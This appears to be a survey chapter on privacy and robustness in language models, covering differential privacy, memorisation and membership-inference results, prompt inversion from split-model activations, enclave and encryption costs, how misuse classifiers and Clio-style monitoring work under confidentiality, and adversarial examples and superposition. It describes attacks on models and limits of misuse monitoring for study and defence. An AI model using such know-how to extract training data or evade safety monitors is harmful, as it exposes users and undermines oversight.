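Repeated secrets may be safer in practice than the formula suggests. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the model completed the secret. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B completed at least half of the secrets that appeared 10 times, and Gemma 3 1B completed at least half of those that appeared 50 times.

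Limiting the gradients without adding noise delayed the leakage of secrets for two of the models but did not prevent it. With full DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$, the attack recovered no secrets from any of the four models tested, including VaultGemma. For a secret that appears 50 times, the formula allows an epsilon of 250, so the theorem's guarantee is too weak to explain this result. Only 80 different secrets appeared 50 times, so the true recovery rate could still be a few per cent, and a better attack might recover more.

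The noise that keeps a model from memorizing repeated secrets can also keep it from learning repeated facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, 900 times in all. The number of repetitions a model needs depends on the noise-batch ratio, so this figure doesn't apply to a model trained with VaultGemma's very large batches.

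### Public pretraining and private fine-tuning

Most developers avoid the drawbacks of private pretraining by training a model on public text in the ordinary way and using DP-SGD only when they fine-tune it on sensitive records. The hospital could start with a model that can already recognise most diseases, so the model would rely less on memorising a rare scan.

Fine-tuning can also change far fewer parameters. LoRA, a popular method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In a billion-parameter model, these matrices contain about a million parameters, so with the same amount of noise per parameter, the noise vector is about 32 times shorter.

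The choice of public data also matters. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) presents a private method for choosing a mix of public datasets that suits the sensitive ones. On mathematical web pages with $\varepsilon = 1$, this method gave about 13% lower perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token) than an equal mix. Weakening the privacy guarantee barely reduced perplexity with the equal mix. The experiments used a small, 355-million-parameter model and privately trained only its last layers.

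But text on the public web can still harm the people it describes. Tramèr and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, and Google cited it as a reason to build VaultGemma. If a model memorised someone's address during pretraining, private fine-tuning doesn't remove it, so calling the model "private" is misleading. Pretraining data may also overlap with the sensitive records, which would undermine the guarantee for those records.

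Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested this objection on models whose pretraining data are public. Most of the pretraining passages these models had memorised remained after private fine-tuning. Prefix tuning, which trains only a set of vectors placed before the user's text, removed some of them.

They also ran membership inference attacks on the fine-tuning records. The table gives the probability that their strongest attack ranked a random training record above a random record from outside the training set (0.5 is chance). Without privacy protection, the averages were between 0.93 and 1.00.

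| Fine-tuning method | Data unlike pretraining, ε = 8 | Data unlike pretraining, ε = 0.1 | Data like pretraining, ε = 8 | Data like pretraining, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All parameters | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer only | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data similar to the pretraining data leak more, even when the two sets don't overlap, and that only a very small epsilon gives practical protection. If they are right, choosing public data that resemble the sensitive records would improve the model but also make those records easier to detect.

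However, the figures for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are higher than differential privacy allows. Suppose the attack ranks a training record above an outside record with probability $a$. Swapping the two changes at most two records, so it can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{0.2}$, if we ignore delta. After the swap, the attack ranks the same record, now the outside one, higher with probability $1 - a$. Therefore

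$$a \le e^{0.2}(1-a), \qquad a \le \frac{e^{0.2}}{1+e^{0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

Seven of the eight figures exceed this limit. Either the training was less private than intended, or something other than leakage helped the attack. One possible explanation is that the attackers compared the model with a second one they had trained on a different part of the same data. The figures at $\varepsilon = 8$ are possible because the limit there is practically 1, but the same problem may have inflated them. A weaker attack that used the original pretrained model for comparison scored only about 0.50 to 0.58 on average at $\varepsilon = 8$. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an epsilon of 8 is unsafe, and even weaker evidence that developers need an epsilon as low as 0.1.

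### Who bears the loss

Keeping training data private can reduce accuracy for some groups more than the average shows. Feldman cites early private image classifiers that scored 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. His theory predicts that rare groups bear most of such losses, because a model can learn about a common group without depending on any one member. He argues that this explains experiments in which less frequent groups lost more accuracy than others.

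Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients belong to rare groups, and training the model privately lowers its accuracy only for them, from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by just two points, which the hospital might consider acceptable, even though the model misdiagnoses most of these patients. Patients with the most unusual records, who may have the most to fear from exposure, would also get the worst predictions.

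In a language model, this loss can appear as hallucination, or confident but false text. Ramesh and colleagues had models write Wikipedia articles from the articles' titles, and a second language model checked each claim against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B, private | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
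| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, so this comparison also does not isolate the effect of privacy. Still, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on science, even though it had probably seen the Wikipedia articles, which were written after GPT-2's training ended.

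A fairer test fine-tuned one model, GPT-J, on new Wikipedia articles with and without privacy. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised its score from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8% with $\varepsilon = 16$ and left it at 31.6% with $\varepsilon = 8$, slightly below the score before fine-tuning. Privacy therefore mostly stopped the model from learning new facts and did not noticeably damage the facts it had learned in pretraining. The privately trained model still wrote whole articles, but it filled gaps in its knowledge with errors.

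Five students who checked claims from 30 of the AI topics also found more unsupported ones in the private model's articles. Their check matters because the automatic checker's results often differed from people's judgments about which claims the source supported.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made more factual errors, so a hospital that judged a private model by perplexity, the usual measure, could miss the errors that matter most. Training the model to express uncertainty might help, but the study did not test this.

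### Federated learning, deduplication and unlearning

Several less demanding methods reduce the exposure of training data but don't limit what a model can reveal about it. In federated learning, for example, each hospital trains a shared model on its own scans and sends only parameter updates to a central server, which combines them. The scans never leave the hospital, but the updates and the finished model can still reveal information about them. To guarantee a limit on what can be revealed, the hospitals would have to add differential privacy and accept its drawbacks.

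Deduplication removes repeated passages before training. It is cheap, and it helps because models reproduce repeated text far more often than unrepeated text. But it can miss a fact repeated in different words, and a model can still memorise a passage that appears only once.

Unlearning tries to make a finished model behave as if it had never trained on a certain record. Retraining from scratch without the record achieves this but takes about as much computation as the original training. Other methods use less computation by adjusting the existing parameters. Passing a test afterwards does not prove that the information is gone, since compressing the model's weights can sometimes bring it back.

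## Keeping users' data private while the model runs

Differential privacy in training protects only the records in the training data, so it doesn't protect the prompts that people later send to the model. It would protect a prompt only if the provider kept the prompt and later trained another model on it.

Hiding a prompt from the server's operator requires other methods, which differ in whom the user still has to trust and how much they slow the model down.

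### Small models on the user's device

If the model runs on the user's own phone or computer, the prompt never leaves the device. The user only has to trust the device and its software, and no encryption slows the model down. But the device limits the model's size, because it has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token. A model with 3 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, so a phone that reads 50 gigabytes a second can generate at most about 33 tokens a second. Apple reported in 2024 that its model of roughly this size generated 30 tokens a second on an iPhone 15 Pro.

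A model with 200 billion parameters would take up 100 gigabytes, far more than a phone can hold. Phone users who want this kind of privacy therefore have to use a less capable model. A hospital can buy a server large enough for a better model, but the server is expensive if it stands idle most of the day.

### Removing personal details from the prompt

A user who needs a larger, remote model can have a small local model edit the prompt first. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Veilmind-4B, to do this. It lists the sensitive statements in a prompt, then keeps, removes or replaces each one. After the remote model replies, Veilmind-4B puts the withheld details back into the answer. Each query therefore needs several extra runs of the local model.

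The user must trust the remote provider with whatever remains in the prompt, which turned out to be a lot. Even in the mode that puts privacy first, 40.5% of the sensitive statements reached the provider. The results for the separate stages roughly explain this figure. Veilmind-4B missed about 27% of the statements and chose to keep about 18% of those it found:

$$0.273 + 0.727 \times 0.179 \approx 0.40$$

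The judge that measured the leaks was the same language model that had taught Veilmind-4B, so people might have counted differently.

Better detection could reduce the 27%, but some tasks need the sensitive details. An appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment has to mention the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues removed one kind of detail at a time and had an automatic scorer compare the answers. When users wanted a specific task done, removing details about their relationships and social position lowered the score by 14 points, while removing health details made almost no difference on average. Replacing health details with invented ones scored about 14 points lower than deleting them, because the remote model then worked from false information. A fixed list of forbidden words can't determine which details a task needs, so the user also has to trust the local model to choose what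 to remove.

### Splitting the model between device and server

The device can instead run the first few layers of a large model and send only the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. But an attacker can recover most of the prompt from these activations. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, split three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters after the fourth layer. Without a defence, their attacks recovered 85 to 97% of the prompt's tokens. Splitting the model later hardly helped. On medical notes, an attacker recovered 85% of the tokens after layer 4 of a 32-layer model and 81% after layer 16.

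Some defences add a small learned correction to the activations. An attacker who trains on the corrected activations can usually undo the correction, because it hides information without removing it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues therefore compress the activations into a much shorter list of numbers, which permanently discards some information. Rare words such as drug names tend to be lost first, while common words survive.

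At the paper's recommended setting, a newly trained attacker still recovered 54 to 63% of the tokens sent to LLaMA-2-7B. (The paper's comparison with other defences gives about 51%, but this figure matches its results for the attacker used to train the defence, which recovered slightly fewer tokens.) On medical notes, the defence more than doubled the model's perplexity, from 25.9 to 60.1. It added only 5.6 to 8.4% to the response time, so it harms capability more than speed.

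Part of that cost is unavoidable. Let $x$ be the prompt, $A$ the activations the device sends and $y$ the next token. If $I$ measures how much information one contains about another, then

$$I(A;y) \le I(A;x)$$

so activations that help to predict the next token must reveal something about the prompt. But predicting one token takes far less information than reconstructing a whole prompt, so the theorem doesn't show that half the tokens must leak. A better defence may be possible. It would still leave the answer exposed in this set-up, because the server computes each next token.

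### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the operator's administrators. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operator never holds. When the enclave starts, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software inside it, a step called attestation. The user's device checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then sends the prompt, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

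Inside the enclave, the model works on unencrypted data, so its calculations run at nearly full speed. The delays come from encrypting traffic between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with and without protection. Each instruction from the main processor to the graphics chip took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. In a test program that sent 181 instructions for each token, protection made each token take 2.4 times as long. When the program sent the instructions as one bundle, each token took only 4% longer with protection.

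Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their throughput, while standard software lost 30 to 40% in unfavourable settings. Training a model inside enclaves was 10 to 13% slower on eight chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in low figures. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of only 4 to 8% on Nvidia's older H100 chip.

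The user must trust the chip manufacturers and the software inside the enclave. Both benchmark results concern speed, so they provide no evidence about whether that trust is justified.

### Multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several computers work together on data that none of them can read alone. Suppose a prompt contains the number 7. The user's device splits it into two random-looking shares, 31 and −24, and sends one to each of two servers. To multiply the number by a weight of 3, the servers multiply their own shares and get 93 and −72, which add up to the right answer, 21. (Real systems draw the shares from a range so large that one share alone reveals nothing.)

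This works for multiplying by weights and adding, but not for a neural network's non-linear steps. One common non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero. If each server applied it to its own share, the results would be 31 and 0, which don't add up to 7. The servers must therefore exchange disguised intermediate results at every non-linear step, and a language model has many of these steps.

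*Comet* (2025) reports that existing methods needed over 60 minutes to read a 512-token prompt and write 16 tokens with Llama2-7B. Communication over a 5-gigabit-per-second connection took more than 90% of that time. Even if communication were instant, the calculation would take several minutes.

The user must also trust that the servers' operators won't combine their shares. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this assumption and the heavy communication as the main drawbacks. In a two-party version, the user's device holds one share, so the user needn't trust a second company, but the device must stay online and do part of the computation. *EncFormer* (2026) combines a two-party protocol with homomorphic encryption and cuts the response time by a factor of 1.3 to 9.8 compared with earlier combinations.

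### Fully homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a single server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only the user holds the key. The operator can learn the length of the prompt but not its content, so the user needs to trust only the encryption and the device that holds the key. FHE's standard guarantee covers only confidentiality, so an operator could run a cheaper model than it promised. Detecting that would require a separate proof of which model ran.

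Most of these systems use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. The server can add ciphertexts, multiply them and rotate their contents. It approximates other functions, such as the exponential, using these operations. Each ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

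*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) gives figures for GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019. A ciphertext allows 13 successive multiplications before it must be refreshed, and each refresh takes 0.37 seconds on an H100. Writing one token takes 544 seconds, of which about 395 are spent on 1,072 refreshes.

The approximations need not make the model worse. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) found in *Cachemir* that Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 8.83 both with and without them. For the user, the trade-off is therefore almost entirely between privacy and computation.

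Processing a prompt has become much faster because the server can handle all its tokens together. With Llama-3-8B and a 128-token prompt, an adapted older method took 1,652 seconds on one H100, and Fan and colleagues reduced this to 366 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Using eight chips more than doubles the total chip time, from 94.5 to about 202 chip-seconds.

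Writing an answer is slower because each token depends on the one before. The user's device could decrypt the scores after every step, choose a token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat found that generating 16 tokens this way with GPT-2 small would keep the device online for 4.7 hours and reduce the server's work by only 2.2%.

Their system chooses the token on the server instead. The server computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. It then multiplies this list by the table of token vectors, which gives the chosen token's vector without revealing which token it is. The user can go offline until the answer is ready. Reading the prompt takes 4,630 seconds, and generating each token then takes 544 seconds.

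For Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues estimated 1.61 minutes per token on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, by adding up timings of the model's parts. Kanpak and Unat project about 26 minutes just to refresh the ciphertexts. The two systems pack and refresh ciphertexts differently, and both figures are calculations rather than timings of a complete answer.

### The price of a million tokens

If a provider rents a chip by the hour, the chip's contribution to the price is

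$$\text{price per million tokens} = \frac{\text{hourly rent} \times 10^6}{3600 \times \text{tokens per second}}$$

The table is based on an invented example in which a chip rents for £1.50 an hour and normally generates 1,000 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model shared among many users. It applies the measured losses for enclaves and the lower estimate for FHE to those figures.

| Method | Tokens per second | Price per million tokens |
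|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,000 | £0.42 |
| Enclave with a 3% loss | 970 | £0.43 |
| Enclave with a 40% loss | 600 | £0.69 |
| FHE at 1.61 minutes per token | 0.01 | about £40,000 |

With FHE, one chip would need about three years to write the million tokens. If each token took 26 minutes instead, the price would be about £660,000. *ROSETTA*, by Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), uses a second encryption scheme for some of the non-linear steps and is 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than *Cachemir*. If that speedup held here, the price of the three-year run would fall to between £19,000 and £27,000.

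These prices are falling fast, and no theorem keeps them high. On one A100, You and colleagues ran encrypted inference with BERT-Base, a small model often used to classify text, about 24 times faster than the time published for an earlier system. Inference took 15 seconds on an H100, which would cost less than a penny at the same rent. A hospital could therefore already afford FHE to sort patients' letters with a small model, but not to run a chatbot.

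### Enclaves at Apple and Google

Large companies that offer confidential use of big models have mostly chosen enclaves or similar protected hardware. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes the servers Apple uses for requests too demanding for its devices. The servers delete a user's data after answering, and they have no remote login that would let an administrator read a request. Apple publishes the fingerprint of every software version in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose software is listed there. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address.

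Outside researchers can inspect the published software and run it on a Mac, and Apple has offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. But researchers can't examine the chips in Apple's data centres. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so users still depend heavily on one company.

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips in a protected environment, and Google says that even its own staff cannot access the data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system before launch and found, among other problems, that the timing of messages through the relay could in some circumstances reveal who had sent them. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once.

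Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is free of flaws. Enclave hardware also has weaknesses. Programs on the same machine can sometimes recover secrets from response times or patterns of memory use. People with physical access can tap the connection between the processor and its memory. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, academic researchers did this with cheap equipment and obtained keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass as an enclave.

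Manufacturers generally say that their enclaves don't defend against physical attacks of this kind. This is a serious gap, because the enclave is supposed to keep out the operator, who has physical access to the hardware. Guards, cameras and outside audits make it harder to carry out an attack unnoticed, but they protect data much less than encryption with a key that only the user has.

### Checking for misuse without reading conversations

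A provider that can't read conversations can't check them for misuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, need the text of each exchange or the activations Claude computes from it. Engineers also learn about faults from real conversations. If a confidential medical chatbot starts giving wrong doses, the provider may not find out until a user complains.

With FHE, the server could run a safety classifier on the encrypted conversation, but only the user could decrypt the verdict. In principle, the server could multiply the encrypted answer by 0 whenever the encrypted verdict was "harmful", so that the user received nothing useful. The provider still wouldn't know that anyone had tried to misuse the model, and the classifier would add to an already enormous amount of computation.

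An enclave can run a classifier on readable text, and a linear probe can do this with little extra computing. If the classifier only blocks answers and reports nothing, it doesn't weaken the user's privacy. But then the provider can't ban people who keep trying until an attack works. An enclave that deletes everything after each answer also can't detect someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking conversations.

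If the enclave reports suspicious accounts, it reveals something about innocent users. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier catches nine of the ten. If it also flags 0.05% of ordinary conversations, the rate at which Anthropic's final system refused them, it will raise about 500 false alarms. About 98% of the reported users will have done nothing wrong. Staff could clear them by reading their conversations, but that would break the promise of confidentiality for about 500 people.

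The provider also has to decide whether to publish the classifier. Publishing it lets attackers practise against it on their own computers, but keeping it secret stops outsiders from checking that it reports only what the provider claims.

Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports only patterns found across many conversations. A language model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, and the system groups similar ones. Claude then writes a description of each group that leaves out personal details. Clio drops groups that are too small, and a final automatic check removes descriptions that still seem to contain private information.

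Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it knew, and Clio reconstructed how common each topic was with 94% accuracy. In a separate privacy test, a language model checked each stage for personal information and found practically none in the final output. However, artificial conversations may be easier to sort than real ones, and a language model can miss details that would identify someone to a colleague or relative. If all the employees of one company asked about the same secret project, Clio's description of their conversations could reveal the project without naming anyone.

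Clio also has to process readable conversations to summarise them, so the provider's computers still have access to everything. Anthropic excluded some customers whose contracts forbid it to retain their data, so it couldn't use Clio to look for misuse among them. In 2025, Google described a stricter design that summarises data inside an enclave and adds differential privacy to the results.

Differential privacy for each user makes the reports safer, but it also prevents them from exposing a lone attacker. Suppose an alarm based on such a report goes off by accident 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one dangerous user can raise that probability to at most about 2.7%, plus $\delta$, whatever algorithm is used. The report can still reveal a campaign involving hundreds of accounts. The limit also doesn't apply to a classifier that blocks a dangerous answer inside the enclave, because the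 result goes only to the user who asked.

**Limited retention.** A provider can also keep readable conversations for a short time and then delete them. For example, OpenAI's standard terms for developers have allowed it to keep records for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Investigators can then connect suspicious conversations and check false alarms, which they can't do with aggregate reports. But during those 30 days, the conversations are exposed to the provider's staff, hackers and courts. The provider may also have to keep them longer. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case.

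## Interpretability and robustness: where they help and where they hinder each other

Networks that resist altered images are often easier to understand than ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues saw this when they plotted how strongly a change in each pixel would affect the loss (the gradient). The plot looks like random noise for an ordinary network, but shows edges and outlines that people recognise for an adversarially trained one. Researchers have looked for the reason in the training data and in how networks store what they learn.

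### Features that predict but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the vulnerability of image classifiers to patterns that help to predict the label but that people can't see. They treat a feature as a function $f(x)$ of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

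$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le r} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose the hospital's network can use two measurements. The size of a white patch averages +1 in patients with pneumonia and −1 in healthy patients, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each measurement alone gives the right diagnosis 84% of the time and has a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2, the patch's usefulness falls to 0.57 and the texture's to −0.71, so the texture now indicates the wrong diagnosis. Ordinary training favours neither measurement, because both reduce the loss equally.

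To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and chose a random target class for each training image. They changed the pixels slightly until the classifier predicted that class, then relabelled the image to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and the whole collection looks mislabelled to people. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

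| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the visible features consistently point to the wrong class, yet the network learned enough from the invisible ones to score far above the 10% that guessing would achieve on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues also built a set of images that mainly kept the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust network.

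An explanation that people find meaningful has to leave out any pattern they can't see. If a network relies on such patterns, its explanations can't be both plausible and faithful. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that no tool applied after training can solve this problem, and that developers have to change what the network learns.

### Why robust gradients look familiar

Ilyas and colleagues also proved, for two classes that follow normal distributions, that adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the visible difference between the classes. In the hospital's example, an ordinary classifier gives each measurement a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 1 for the patch and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the texture, so the gradient is ten times as steep along a pattern that nobody can see. Adversarial training has the effect of replacing each variance $s$ with a larger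 one,

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + c + \sqrt{cs + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where $c$ grows with the strength of the attack. With $c = 0.25$, the patch's variance rises from 1 to 1.46 and the texture's from 0.01 to 0.31. The weights become 0.69 and 0.33, so the patch now counts about twice as much as the texture. The angle between the gradient and the line connecting the two class averages falls from 79° to 20°.

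Making networks more interpretable also seems to make them more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad found this when they trained image classifiers directly to have recognisable gradients. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, list several other techniques for improving interpretability that also improve robustness, such as penalising large input gradients. It makes sense that this penalty helps, since a small gradient means by definition that a very small change to the image has little effect.

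A recognisable gradient is a limited explanation. It shows which pixels most affect the network's output when one image changes slightly, but not how the network combines them.

Later work has limited the claims about invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed damaging changes from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from visible features that leaked into the altered images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether invisible features should be called useful. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone,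 not just predict labels. Invisible features therefore cause some of the vulnerability, but probably not all of it.

### Three features in two neurons

The other explanation concerns superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder must still be able to recover each feature. A neuron that responds to several concepts doesn't prove superposition, because the feature directions could be perpendicular to one another but not aligned with individual neurons.

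Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store three features. It can give them directions 120° apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The layer's activation is $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The next layer reads a feature by projecting $h$ onto its direction. Any two of these directions have an inner product of −0.5, so the reading for feature 1 is

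$$v_1 \cdot h = a_1 - 0.5\,a_2 - 0.5\,a_3$$

The last two terms are interference. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A non-linear step replaces the negative readings with zero, so the network recovers all three features exactly from two neurons. If features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, their readings each fall to 0.5, but this rarely happens when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

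An attacker can create combinations of features that natural inputs almost never contain. Suppose a feature counts as present when its reading is above 0.5, and the attacker can change each feature's strength by 0.26.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength before the attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading before the attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength after the attack | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
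| Reading after the attack | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 is still clearly present, but the network no longer detects it. With three neurons and perpendicular directions, the reading would be 0.74, and the attacker would have to change feature 1 by at least 0.5 to hide it. The effect grows with the number of overlapping features. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, a change of size $d$ in all 101 features can shift its reading by up to $d(1 + 100 \times 0.1) = 11d$.

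If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, it also explains why robust networks are easier to interpret, since their features overlap less and a single neuron can represent a single concept. Robustness would then also reduce capability, because the network would have to store fewer features in the same number of neurons.

### Tests in toy networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. In small artificial networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper made no firm claim that the same thing happens in practice.

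Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks affect each other, using networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. But vulnerability dropped temporarily when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, and robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend on how the overlaps between features are arranged, as well as on how many there are.

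The two explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave the same kind of network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The weak ones represented the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, even where ordinary training kept all 100. With fewer features to store, the network had less superposition.

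However, the set-up almost guarantees this result. A strong feature could reach 6 and a weak one only 0.2, while the attack budget was 10% of the average input's length. In the sparsest setting, the budget was about 1, five times the highest value of a weak feature. The attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so storing them was of little use. The experiment shows that invisible features and superposition can belong to one causal chain, but it doesn't show that this happens in real images.

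Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the theory to predict individual attacks. In their small linear network, the most efficient way to turn class $j$ into class $k$ is to change the input in the direction

$$\delta \propto W^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. Standard attacks, which know nothing of this formula, found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match, and random changes scored 0). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

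The theory also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the training data allowed many arrangements of the features and each network learned a different one, but 98% transferred when correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

### Tests in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the last step of vision transformers, which classify images. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also changes the scores for horses and ships, and the overlaps between the class directions should predict these side effects. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The two-dimensional layer also cut ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%,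 so the theory worked best in a network too inaccurate for practical use.

A network without a narrow layer can still behave as if it had one. As the researchers strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

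Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier. They could not control its superposition directly, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training and used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for superposition. This error was lower for the more robust versions, which suggests less superposition. But the error could also have fallen because the activations varied along fewer dimensions, whether or not the features overlapped.

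At the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features each, while images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351, as the theory predicts. Images altered by a one-step attack activated 128, almost the same as ordinary images.

### Evidence against the superposition explanation

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, and it failed. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively represents:

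$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Here $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all feature activation, $N$ is the number of neurons, and $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. Four equally active features count as 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, they count as about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, $\psi$ is 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second.

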